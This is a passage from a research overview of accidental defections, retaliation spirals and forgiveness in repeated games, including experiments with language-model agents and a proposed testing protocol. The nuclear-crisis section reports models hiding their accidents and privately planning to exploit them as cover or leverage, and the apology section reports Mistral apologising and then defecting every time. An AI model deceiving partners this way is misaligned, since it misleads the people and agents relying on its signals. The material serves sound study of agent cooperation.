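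Let p be the learned probability that the partner will intend to cooperate after both intended to cooperate. Setting h = 1 − p in the earlier formula gives the probability that a single defection was an accident, so an accident is the more likely explanation when p is above 1 − ε.

An agent that looks m rounds ahead can consider several defections together. Mahadew and Shock compare a partner that means to cooperate in all m rounds, which has probability pᵐ, with one that means to defect in all of them, to which they assign the rest. The agent can attribute up to

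k* = ⌊½(m + ln[pᵐ/(1 − pᵐ)] / ln[(1 − ε)/ε])⌋

defections to noise, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Their condition for cooperation to survive is that pᵐ stays above one half. This is a rough test, because it treats a partner that means to defect once in five rounds as hostile throughout.

The table shows what happened when two such agents, each looking five rounds ahead, played 30 games of 5,000 rounds at each noise level. The learned probabilities come from round 500.

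| Error rate | Learned p | Chance that one defection was an accident | Defections in five rounds attributed to noise | p⁵ | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.954 | 52% | Up to 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10% | 0.907 | 52% | Up to 2 | 61% | 60% |
| 15% | 0.761 | 36% | Up to 2 | 26% | 25% |

The agents could still interpret a run of moves at 15% noise. A limit of two defections in five rounds would clear 97% of partners that meant to cooperate throughout and catch 97% of those that meant to defect throughout. Cooperation collapsed because p had fallen, so a partner was more likely than not to defect on purpose at some point in the next five rounds. (The close match between p⁵ and actual cooperation rests on only three noise levels, as the researchers point out.)

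The fall in p comes from a chain of events that begins with accidents:

1. Noise turns several of A's cooperative moves into defections, and B concludes that A has probably become hostile.
2. B defects on purpose.
3. A concludes that B meant to defect, which is correct, and defects on purpose too.
4. B sees A's deliberate defection, which seems to confirm its original mistake.
5. Both agents add hostile intentions to their tables, so p falls and each forgives less the next time.

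Recovery is difficult because the agents are less forgiving once they have stopped cooperating. At 5% noise, a single defection is more likely to be an accident than deliberate only if the probability that the partner intended to cooperate was above 95%. That probability was only 88% after both agents had intended to defect, and 45% after the agent had intended to defect while its partner intended to cooperate.

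A tit-for-tat partner has no beliefs that an accident could change, so it breaks the chain and the agent's estimate of p stays high. Against tit-for-tat, agents that inferred intentions cooperated more than agents that considered only the moves played, but this advantage disappeared at 25% noise. In games between copies of the same agent, cooperation among agents that ignored intentions fell gradually as noise increased, and at 15% noise they did better than agents that inferred intentions.

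### Is accurate inference to blame?

Mahadew and Shock are only partly right to call the spiral "not a failure of inference but a consequence of its accuracy". Agent A correctly infers that agent B meant to defect, but B had already misjudged A, and A doesn't understand why B turned hostile. Each agent also assumes that its partner responds in a fixed way, when the partner's responses change with the agent's own behaviour. Mahadew and Shock acknowledge this error in the model.

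The agents also ignore information about their own slips. An agent can see when noise has flipped its move, but its table predicts the partner's response from the intended moves alone. So if B retaliates against A's slip, A records the retaliation as unprovoked hostility after mutual cooperation. Contrite tit-for-tat, by contrast, uses the information about its own slip to accept the retaliation.

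Two changes greatly reduced the collapse without altering the error rate or Bayes' rule. In shorter games at 10% noise, agents that updated their tables every 50 rounds cooperated with each other in 74% of rounds, compared with 17% for agents that updated every five. In the full-length games at 15% noise, starting with tables that favoured reciprocity raised mutual cooperation from 26% to 71%. Mahadew and Shock tested these starting tables only in games between copies of the same agent, so the results don't show whether a cheat could exploit them. They also suggest, but did not test, letting agents forget old evidence or detect when a partner has changed.

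*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) provides better evidence that sound reasoning can sustain a conflict. Its two players follow Bayes' rule and understand each other's reasoning. They repeatedly choose between peace and attack, take turns moving first, and care only about the current round. Normal players like mutual peace best, while hostile players always attack. Occasionally the player moving second misreads a peaceful move as an attack.

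Suppose each player initially gives the other a 10% chance of being hostile, and players misread 5% of peaceful moves as attacks. If B misreads A's first move, B's estimate that A is hostile rises to 69%, and B attacks when its turn comes to move first. A sees what looks like an attack but doesn't know about B's misreading. B might be hostile, B might have misread A, or A might have misread B. A's estimate that B is hostile therefore rises only to 53%.

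If a peaceful player would lose as much from being attacked as it would gain from peace, a peaceful first move is worthwhile only when that estimate is below about 47%. A therefore attacks too. B knows that even a normal player would attack at this point, so it learns nothing from A's move, and the conflict never ends.

Sound reasoning no longer traps the players in conflict if A can see what B saw. A then knows why B attacked and keeps making peaceful moves until B reads one correctly. Hostile players never make a peaceful move, so B then knows that A is normal. Two normal players are therefore certain to reach lasting peace eventually.

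Forgetting can also help. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models successive generations with little information about the past. A generation eventually concludes that the conflict probably began by mistake and tries cooperating again, although a later misperception can start another conflict.

### Apologies between language models

Agents that can communicate can explain an accident more directly. An agent that makes an execution error can apologise for it. After a misperception, the punisher can report what it saw, since the accused doesn't know it has anything to explain.

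In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested how four language models use apologies. They told two copies of the same model the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma round that neither had played. Each copy decided whether to apologise, in at most 30 words, and saw the other's decision and message before choosing its next move. In a second experiment, a copy that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. The prompts presented the earlier defection as a choice, so the results don't show how these models respond to an apology for an accident.

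GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 distinguished less clearly between rounds in which they had defected and rounds in which they had not. When the prompt gave no earlier history, Mistral apologised every time its partner had defected while it had cooperated. Claude apologised for exploiting its partner in about 70% of cases if both had apologised one round earlier, but in only 23% if only Claude had.

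The table shows what happened after a model apologised for defecting on a cooperator. The first two columns of results come from the experiment with free apologies, and the last two come from the experiment with optional payments.

| Model | Apologiser cooperated next | Partner cooperated next | Apologies with a payment | Both cooperated after a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
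| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

When GPT-5.5 or Gemini made a free apology, it reliably cooperated, but its partner often defected anyway. Claude cooperated more often when it apologised than when it didn't (73% against 41%). After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often with an apology (49%) than without one (94%).

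Payments seemed to help Gemini. When it apologised without paying, it always cooperated next, but its partner defected in 18 of 22 cases. When it paid, both always cooperated. Claude showed the reverse pattern, as both players cooperated after 9 of 16 unpaid apologies but only 3 of 14 paid ones. The models chose when to pay, so we can't tell from these comparisons what effect the payments had.

An apology can precede an attack. In the payment experiment, Mistral apologised in all 30 cases where its partner had exploited it, said it wanted to rebuild trust, and then defected every time. Its partner cooperated in 21 of those cases. Ufeoshi and colleagues can't say whether this was persuasion or confusion. In its messages, Mistral recommended that both agents choose the defecting option, as if that were cooperation, and Claude made the same mistake in some of its messages.

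### What makes an apology credible

If agents could apologise without losing points and always be forgiven, a cheat could defect and apologise in every round, earning 5 points each time. Partners would have to stop accepting apologies, including honest ones.

A payment from the defector to its partner can solve this problem even if nobody can tell accidents from attacks, as fines paid to the other player do under imperfect monitoring. With the payoffs used here, a payment of more than 2 points makes defecting on a cooperator unprofitable, and a payment of 3 also covers the partner's loss. Contrite tit-for-tat loses the same 3 points when it accepts one round of retaliation.

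A good record can make an apology believable even when apologising requires no sacrifice. Au and Nau retell a British officer's story from the First World War trenches, in which shells landed while British and German soldiers were standing in the open. A German climbed onto his parapet, apologised and blamed the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the British believed him because the German infantry's earlier behaviour had shown that it wanted to keep the peace.

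A hypocrite can build up a good record too, and Au and Nau doubt that any communication protocol can be guaranteed to reveal which moves went wrong unless the agents fully trust each other. But an agent can use Hutter's test to compare the number of claimed accidents with the known error rate. At 5% noise, 28 accidents in 400 rounds are plausible, but 40 are not. The data-swapping companies could also share their disks' error logs, so that a cheat would have to forge a log entry as well as send an apology.

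## How do language-model agents respond to accidents?

Language-model agents usually cooperate somewhat less after an accident. The size of the drop depends heavily on the model and on how the prompt describes the situation. Most of the evidence comes from strategies that models wrote in advance. Only a few experiments have forced a bad move on an agent during live play, and most of the models tested are no longer the latest.

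### Strategies written in advance

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model described its strategies in ordinary language, and GPT-4o turned the descriptions into programs. For each model and prompt, the researchers requested 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. The programs then played one another for 1,000 rounds, with and without a 10% chance that each move would flip. Because the models did not play the games themselves, the experiment tests how well they plan for accidents rather than how they react to one.

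Without noise, cooperative strategies earned almost the full 3 points a round against each other. With noise and the default prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies earned 2.62 against each other and Claude's earned 2.07. For comparison, the next table gives the long-run payoffs of some simple strategies at the same noise level.

| Two copies of the same strategy, 10% noise | Payoff per round |
|---|---|
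| Unconditional cooperation | 2.89 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in three | 2.74 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.60 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in ten | 2.52 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 |
| Grim trigger | 1.29 |

Unconditional cooperators lose 0.11 points a round to slips alone. GPT-4o's strategies lost another 0.27 because of how they reacted to slips, and Claude's lost another 0.82. GPT-4o's strategies therefore did about as well as win-stay, lose-shift, while Claude's did worse than tit-for-tat.

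Willis and colleagues describe most of the cooperative and neutral strategies as broadly similar to tit-for-tat, but many of Claude's were harsher. One possible cause is that Claude's strategies often compared their running score with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's did not. Suppose a strategy defects whenever it is behind. If its opponent defects once by accident, the strategy falls 5 points behind and starts defecting. If the opponent then defects too, both earn 1 point a round, so the gap stays at 5 and the strategy never stops defecting. The researchers did not test this explanation.

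They estimated that about half of the rounds between Claude's cooperative strategies ended in mutual defection, but the payoffs suggest a somewhat lower figure. With independent 10% errors, the players make different moves in at least 18% of rounds. Since the average payoff was 2.07, at most 42% of rounds can have ended in mutual defection.

### Why a real-world description helped Claude

Claude's strategies coped much better with noise when the prompt described a realistic situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and avoided the language of game theory. Claude first wrote a plan for that situation and then adapted it to the game. Its cooperative strategies earned 2.64 against each other without noise and 2.51 with it, a drop little bigger than the slips alone would cause. Asking Claude to criticise and rewrite its strategy, in a third prompt, didn't help, and noise reduced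 the payoff from 2.86 to 2.05.

Willis and colleagues suggest that Claude understood accidental aggression better when it considered a real situation. But the description of that situation may simply have made all its strategies milder. Claude's aggressive strategies also did better under noise with this prompt, earning 2.19 against each other instead of 1.51, and they were hard to distinguish from the cooperative ones. Without noise, however, the cooperative strategies earned 0.35 points a round less with this prompt than with the default one.

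A developer can't assume that an agent that handles accidents well under one description will do so under another. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) studies this sensitivity by changing the framing of the game and the format in which a model sees its history.

### Newer models are still vulnerable

Willis and colleagues also let the strategies compete in simulated populations of 12 agents, using what biologists call a Moran process. Each agent had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy of that type for every match. After all the agents had played each other, the simulation copied one agent, favouring high scorers, and the copy replaced a randomly chosen agent. This continued until all 12 agents had the same attitude.

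Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the test with four newer models, running 500 simulations for each condition instead of the original study's 100. The table shows how often populations that started with four agents of each attitude became entirely aggressive. If attitude made no difference to success, this would happen a third of the time.

| Model | Default prompt, no noise → noise | Real-world description, no noise → noise | Self-criticism, no noise → noise |
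|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% → 16% | 13% → 23% | 19% → 28% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% → 14% | 12% → 31% | 4% → 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% → 15% | 14% → 17% | 16% → 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 24% | 5% → 28% | 23% → 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% → 20% | 24% → 40% | 21% → 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% → 31% | 19% → 36% | 27% → 32% |

Noise increased aggressive outcomes for the newer models in all 12 combinations of model and prompt. In most combinations, aggressive strategies still took over less than a third of the time, so they remained at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than without noise.

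The effect was often larger when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive. Under the default prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative and neutral strategies usually overcame this majority without noise, and only 12% of populations became aggressive, compared with 60% with noise. Across all the newer models and prompts, the share of populations that became aggressive ranged from 12% to 65% without noise and from 52% to 77% with it.

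The share of populations that became entirely cooperative changed less consistently. With equal starting numbers, noise reduced it by 28 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini with the self-criticism prompt, but increased it by one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same prompt.

### Have newer models improved?

Zúñiga Bolívar expected newer models to cope better with noise. Averaged over the three prompts, noise reduced cooperative outcomes by about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He calls this suggestive but not conclusive, mainly because the older figures came from only 100 simulations per condition. He puts the standard error of the difference at about 7.8 points, larger than the 7-point improvement.

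Running the older model again with 500 simulations would have reduced this uncertainty, but Zúñiga Bolívar decided against it because adding an experiment after seeing the results could have biased his conclusions. Each result also depends on one set of 75 strategies, and more simulations would not show whether a fresh set from the same model would behave the same way. The two studies also produced their programs differently, since GPT-4o coded all the strategies in the first study and each provider's own model coded them in the second.

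The apparent improvement also depends on which outcome we count. Cooperative and neutral strategies behaved almost identically in many of these games, so a shift from one to the other is weak evidence of a change in cooperation. On aggressive outcomes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, with noise increasing them by an average of 17 points rather than 12. OpenAI's newer model did worse than GPT-4o on both measures. Noise reduced its cooperative outcomes by 15 points, compared with 6 for GPT-4o, and increased its aggressive outcomes by 17 points, compared with 7.

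Zúñiga Bolívar also cites a later study by Willis and colleagues, in which newer models produced worse outcomes for society in simulations with hundreds of agents. Together, these findings give no good reason to expect a new model to handle accidents better than the one it replaces.

### Does noise let aggression hide?

Noise could favour aggressive strategies by making cooperative ones punish each other by mistake, which lowers their payoffs. Willis and colleagues suggest instead that noise can hide aggression. A victim who suspects an accident has less reason to retaliate, so mild aggression is more likely to go unpunished.

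Their payoff tables allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. Adding noise should reduce what cooperators earn from one another if mistaken punishment is the main cause, and increase what aggressors earn from cooperators if hidden aggression is.

| Model and prompt | Cooperators against each other, no noise → noise | Aggressors against cooperators, no noise → noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 3.00 → 2.62 | 2.09 → 2.17 |
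| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 2.99 → 2.61 | 2.57 → 2.47 |
| GPT-4o, real-world description | 2.82 → 2.74 | 2.29 → 2.53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 2.99 → 2.07 | 1.42 → 1.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 2.86 → 2.05 | 2.18 → 2.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, real-world description | 2.64 → 2.51 | 2.24 → 2.42 |

With the default and self-criticism prompts, most of the change came from cooperators' losses. Under Claude's default prompt, for example, cooperators lost 0.92 points a round against each other, while aggressors gained 0.03 against cooperators.

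With the real-world description, aggressors gained more than cooperators lost. This fits the idea that noise hides aggression, but it doesn't show that any aggression went unnoticed. Noise helps aggressors even when every defection is punished, because a retaliating opponent sometimes cooperates by accident. Two constant defectors each earn 1 point a round without noise and 1.29 with 10% noise, a gain of 0.29, while the aggressors gained only 0.18 and 0.24. Counting how often victims retaliated after deliberate and accidental defections would test the idea directly.

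### Forced betrayals during live play

An agent that chooses each move during the game can react to what has just happened. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Gemini Pro retaliated after a forced defection while playing as one of two firms that choose how much to produce. Each firm earns its output times the difference between 15 and the total output. Both earn 28.1 if each produces 3.75, but only 25 if each produces 5, the competitive level.

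After the two agents had settled on cooperation, the experimenters forced one firm to produce 5.625, the most profitable output for a cheater. Gemini responded by producing 5. The experimenters then cut that firm's output to 2.5, and Gemini went back to 3.75.

The retaliation alone doesn't show that Gemini was punishing the other firm. Against a firm that produces 5.625, producing 5 earns 21.9 and producing 3.75 earns 21.1, so an agent with no interest in punishment would also have increased its output. Gemini's return to cooperation is stronger evidence of forgiveness than its retaliation is of punishment. Against an output of 2.5, it could have earned 39.1 by producing 6.25, but it produced 3.75 and earned 32.8.

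Gemini may have forgiven the other firm only because the concession was so generous. The other firm produced a third less than its cooperative share, which an agent would be unlikely to do if it didn't know it had done anything wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether Gemini would have forgiven a firm that simply went back to 3.75. A retaliation spiral also couldn't develop in those two rounds, because the experimenters controlled the other firm's output. The paper illustrates the response with a single run.

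The prompt may also have caused some of the retaliation. In a related game about sharing network capacity, each agent's prompt included an instruction to punish exploitation in the next round. If the prompt for the production game included a similar instruction, Gemini was following instructions when it retaliated.

In games with more than two agents, cooperation depended on whether the agents could see one another's choices. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome. The researchers call this not entirely rational, because an agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff. But the behavior isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning, because an agent that sees only the total can't tell who cheated, and Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin's theorem shows why that matters for punishment.

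### When a partner's retaliation looks like hostility

A model can prolong a dispute by mistaking a partner that retaliates for one that always defects. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied how this happens in a small, 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against fixed strategies and could see only the previous ten rounds. The researchers split its written reasoning into sentences and, after each one, measured how likely the model was to choose each move and which strategy it attributed to its opponent.

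Reasoning made the model's choices worse against tit-for-tat. The average probability that it would cooperate, which was the best response, fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% by the end. In 95% of the cases where the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat earlier.

The average probability of defection rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. As mutual defections accumulated in the history, the model increasingly misclassified tit-for-tat as constant defection. In one round that the researchers examined closely, it first considered tit-for-tat, then focused on being punished and exploited, and defected.

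The limited history was part of the difficulty. After ten rounds of mutual defection, an opponent playing tit-for-tat has made the same moves as one that always defects, so the model could not tell them apart by reasoning about those rounds. To find out which it faced, it had to cooperate and see how the opponent responded.

The prompt gave each round a 70% chance of being followed by another. If both players keep defecting, the model's expected score from the remaining rounds is 3.3 points. If it starts cooperating with tit-for-tat, its expected score is 7, because the opponent cooperates from the next round on. Cooperating for two rounds against a constant defector earns 1.7 fewer points than defecting. Trying cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is above about 32%. In the last ten rounds, the model's estimate of that chance averaged 43%, but this average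 combines games in which it was confident and right with games in which it was confident and wrong.

The researchers did not inject any accidents, so the results are evidence only about how a dispute continues once it has started. The opponents also never changed their strategies. Larger models may do better, but any agent that sees only the recent past can lose the evidence that its partner once cooperated.

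### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

Agents in simulated crises can increase their sanctions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The study examined escalation in general, not punishment set off by accidents.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) added accidents. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models announced an intended action and privately chose their actual one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The simulation gave each option a severity score that the models couldn't see. Nuclear threats began at 125, the use of nuclear weapons at 450, and strategic nuclear war scored 1,000. The side that took the more severe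 action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Any action with a score of 125 or more could go wrong by accident, in which case the simulation replaced it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The probability of an accident was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the model itself had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high.

These accidents could only make matters worse. Payne's simulation had no accidental restraint, which can end a dispute between two tit-for-tat players.

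In the simulation, the affected model was told that its action had been an accident. The opponent saw the milder action the model had announced and the more severe one that occurred, but not that the difference was accidental. This is execution noise, and the affected model had the information a contrite player needs to end the dispute.

### No model admitted an accident

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and on 46 of the 329 turns. The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents about the accidents, but no model explicitly did so.

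In their private reasoning, models sometimes treated an accident as an advantage. After one accident, Gemini expected its opponent to overestimate its willingness to take risks and planned to "leverage this 'madman' perception to solidify my territorial gains". Claude considered using an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat.

The game gave the models little reason to be honest, because one side's territorial gain was the other's loss and the scenarios warned that backing down would look weak. Their silence therefore doesn't show that they would hide mistakes from a trading partner, when both sides would gain by returning to cooperation. In the experiments by Ufeoshi and colleagues, where the prompt explicitly offered an apology as an option, some models apologized almost every time they had defected.

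The models didn't make amends through their actions either. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose one in any game. The mildest action they took, returning forces to their original positions, made up about 7% of choices.

### Did opponents misread the accidents?

Payne concludes that the models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. He compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude showed a "consistent escalation bias" and that its signals were unreliable.

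The simulation encouraged this interpretation. Each model's prompt included a record of what its opponent had announced and done, which labelled any large gap between the two as a major escalation beyond the signal. The most serious gaps also went into a separate list headed "significant past deceptions", where they could influence the model's assessments for ten turns or more. An accident could therefore appear as a deception, and some of the misreading may have come from this label and not from the model's own judgement.

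Suspicion was also often justified. Both examples that Payne quotes concern Claude, and 60% of Claude's actions with scores above 500 went beyond what it had signaled. With an accident rate of 5% to 15%, accidents can explain only between a twelfth and a quarter of those cases. An opponent that knew nothing else would usually have been right to assume that Claude had escalated deliberately.

The same assumption would have been less reliable against GPT-5.2, whose actions far exceeded its signals on only about 10% of turns. Payne doesn't count how often opponents misread accidents, so his examples can't show whether the models adjusted their judgement to their opponent.

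### Did the accidents change the outcome?

Three strategic nuclear wars occurred in the tournament. Gemini chose one deliberately, and the other two happened when accidents escalated severe nuclear moves by GPT-5.2. In one game GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (score 950), and in the other an expanded nuclear campaign (score 725).

GPT-5.2 had described the campaign as controlled and limited to military targets. Payne's main text explains that an accident caused the resulting war, but some of his notes record it as GPT-5.2's own choice. Anyone who judges an agent from a log of its actions could make the same mistake if the log doesn't mark accidents.

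Both games ended on the turn of the accident, so neither shows how the opponent would have responded. It is also unclear whether the accidents affected who won. Payne describes the simulation as working out each turn's changes in territory before it resolves accidents. If the program follows that order, an accident changes what the opponent sees and remembers but not who gains ground on that turn.

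Accidents earlier in a game could have had a larger effect by provoking retaliation. Opponents became less aggressive after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, so an accidental escalation was unlikely to draw a milder response. But this figure includes both deliberate and accidental actions, and a conflict that was already escalating might have kept escalating without the accident.

Payne reports no games with accidents switched off, so these results have no control group. The three games without an accident can't serve as one, because accidents could happen only after a nuclear-level action. Games with more nuclear escalation therefore had more opportunities for accidents, and the games with the most accidents would tend to be the most violent even if accidents had no effect on the models' behaviour.

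The language of the prompts may also have influenced the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English and asks whether models would be more restrained in other languages. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about all his findings. The simulation provides good evidence that these models kept quiet about their accidents under these rules, but it doesn't show how much of the escalation the accidents caused.

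## How can a developer test whether an agent's punishment will misfire?

A developer can deliberately cause an accident in a game and compare what follows with an otherwise identical game without one. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of this test, in which GPT-4 played with a partner that defected once and then cooperated. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models in the 2023 study often became unforgiving after a defection. A fuller test needs several kinds of accidents and partners.

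### Causing one accident at a time

1. Freeze the policy. For a reinforcement learning agent, switch learning off. For a language model, fix the model version, the prompt and the sampling settings, and erase its memory before every trial.
2. Let cooperation settle. Once both agents have cooperated for, say, 50 rounds, save the state of the game.
3. From that state, cause exactly one accident. In some trials, force the partner to defect, and in others force the tested agent itself to defect. In a third set, show the agent a defection that didn't happen. In a fourth, have the partner make a harmless but unusual move.
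4. Let both agents choose freely again. Record whether the tested agent retaliates, how severely, and how many rounds pass before cooperation returns.
5. Repeat all this with a copy of the agent, with independently trained partners, and with a partner scripted to retaliate.

For comparison, the developer also continues each saved game without an accident. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran several of these steps on frozen pricing agents, but the complete sequence is a proposal.

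A falsified observation has to be consistent. If the agent's record shows that it cooperated and its partner defected, the payoff must be 0, not 3, or a language model may detect the contradiction. The developer leaves the partner's record accurate. The unusual move requires a game with more than two actions. For example, one of the data-swapping agents could send its data ten minutes early or with the columns in a different order.

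Erasing an agent's memory between tests matters because the agent can learn from accidents. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) put language-model agents through nine scenarios, from the mildest disruption to the worst, and let them carry memories from one to the next. The later results therefore mix the effects of harsher conditions and experience.

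The developer should not place the accident near a known end of the game. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* fits equations to Gemini's choices and written reasoning. In these equations, punishment grows in proportion to the partner's deviation but stops in the last round, when it can no longer influence anyone. Such an agent would look forgiving if tested in that round. Where sanctions vary in size, the developer should also vary the harm and record the ratio of harm returned to harm suffered, because the product of two agents' ratios determines whether a dispute between them grows.

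Scripted partners are useful because they apply the same rule to every tested agent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used 13 of them, including grim trigger, a tit-for-tat that forgives 10% of defections, and a rule that punishes for longer each time. A scripted partner can also switch strategies during the game. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) found that language models responded to such switches within a few rounds.

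A developer can also test a language model by describing the accident in the prompt instead of playing the earlier rounds, which takes less computation. Ufeoshi and colleagues used this method, so each of their 8,640 records was a separate trial and rare outcomes came up as often as common ones. But the test measures only the next move, so it can't show how long a dispute lasts.

### Four measures

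The last column of this table gives the results for an agent that always cooperates. This agent plays a copy of itself in the first three rows and a cheat in the fourth.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Agent that never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | Share of trials in which the agent punishes a partner that cooperated | 0 |
| Recovery time | Rounds between the accident and the start of steady mutual cooperation | 0 |
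| Joint payoff lost per accident | Joint payoff without the accident minus joint payoff with it, over the rest of the game | 1 point |
| Gain from disguised defections | Extra payoff for a partner that defects on purpose and passes it off as an accident | 2 points per defection |

The agent that never punishes gets the best possible results on the first three measures, but any partner can exploit it in every round. A developer who reported only those three would rank it above contrite tit-for-tat, which loses 2 points per slip but deters cheating. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing reinforcement learning agents whose inner workings the tester can't see, addresses a similar problem. An agent can avoid every safety violation by ending its task immediately, which makes it "safe but useless". *CORE-RL* therefore counts a trial as a failure if the agent breaks a safety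 limit or misses its goal. Similarly, an agent would fail a punishment test if it punished innocent partners too often or let deliberate cheats profit.

An agent that always defects can also look good, because two such agents have no cooperation for an accident to destroy, so the test results should include the payoff without accidents. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues faced this problem when they compared people with language models. People and models got different results even in undisturbed games, so the researchers measured all groups against one shared baseline.

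Some disputes won't end before the trial does. Excluding those trials would make recovery look faster than it is, so the developer should report the share of trials that ended without recovery.

The developer also needs to measure the false alarm rate separately for each type of accident. Punishing a harmless move is a fault in the rule, but punishment may be unavoidable when an accident makes cooperation look like defection, because the agent sees what it would have seen if its partner had cheated.

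### Looking for a profitable disguise

The fourth measure is the hardest to calculate, because a cheat can choose when to defect. Suppose 5% of moves go wrong by accident and the agent ignores defections as long as they stay below 10%. A cheat can then add one deliberate defection every 20 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the cheat gains 1,000 points and its victim loses 1,500. Under Hutter's running count of defections, which becomes stricter as evidence builds up, the same cheat could add only about 43 defections and gain 86 points.

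*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for learning agents, uses a fixed list of cheating plans. The cheat defects throughout, only early, only after one of nine switching points in the second half, gradually near the end, or only in the last step. A plan counts as exploitative if the cheat gains and its partners lose. An agent that withstands every plan on the list may still be exploitable by another plan. In the pricing audit, a single price cut was rarely profitable, but the best plan against the same agents usually was. For agents with small tables, a developer can calculate the best plan exactly. For other agents, the developer can freeze the agent and train a new partner to exploit it. The partner's gain is a lower limit on what the best plan could gain.

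Scripting every agent's moves is a mistake in this kind of test, because the results don't measure how a trained agent would respond. Another part of the *Coopetition-Gym v1* audit does this, so its exploitation counts describe only the game and are identical for every learning algorithm.

The averaging method also affects the result. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares a deviating agent's profit with its profit in a matching game without the deviation, and averages the percentage difference over 100 periods. If a deviation doubled profit for one period and changed nothing afterwards, this measure would show a gain of only 1%. The total number of points gained per defection is easier to interpret.

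### What zero false alarms in 300 trials proves

If the true false alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A developer who sees no false alarms in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 1% (more precisely, 0.99%). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 299 as the smallest number of trials that supports a limit of 1%. When there are no false alarms, a common shortcut for estimating the limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the harms of medical treatments, recommends this for samples above 30. One false alarm in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the developer then needs 473 trials in total, with no further false alarms,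 to bring it back to 1%.

A test with few trials can miss a substantial failure rate. In the experiments by Ufeoshi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and its partner both cooperated after all 29 of GPT-5.5's paid apologies, but a true failure rate of nearly 10% could still produce that result.

Even a 1% rate produces many misfires when agents interact constantly. If the data-swapping agents exchange data every hour, they complete 10,000 rounds in about 14 months. In that time, each agent would punish an innocent partner about 100 times, or about 200 misfires between them. The damage depends on the third measure. Two generous tit-for-tat players lose 2 points per misperception, or about 400 of the 60,000 points they could earn together. Two tit-for-tat players who misread 1% of all moves lose about 75 points per misperception, or 15,000 in total. A developer would need about 30,000 trials without a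 false alarm to show with 95% confidence that an agent will misfire no more than once on average in 10,000 rounds.

These calculations assume independent trials, and 300 rounds of one game aren't independent because each round depends on the last. GS and colleagues start each trial from a newly drawn state with new random errors. Even then, 300 trials of one trained network give a limit only for that network, because a second training run could produce an agent with a different rule.

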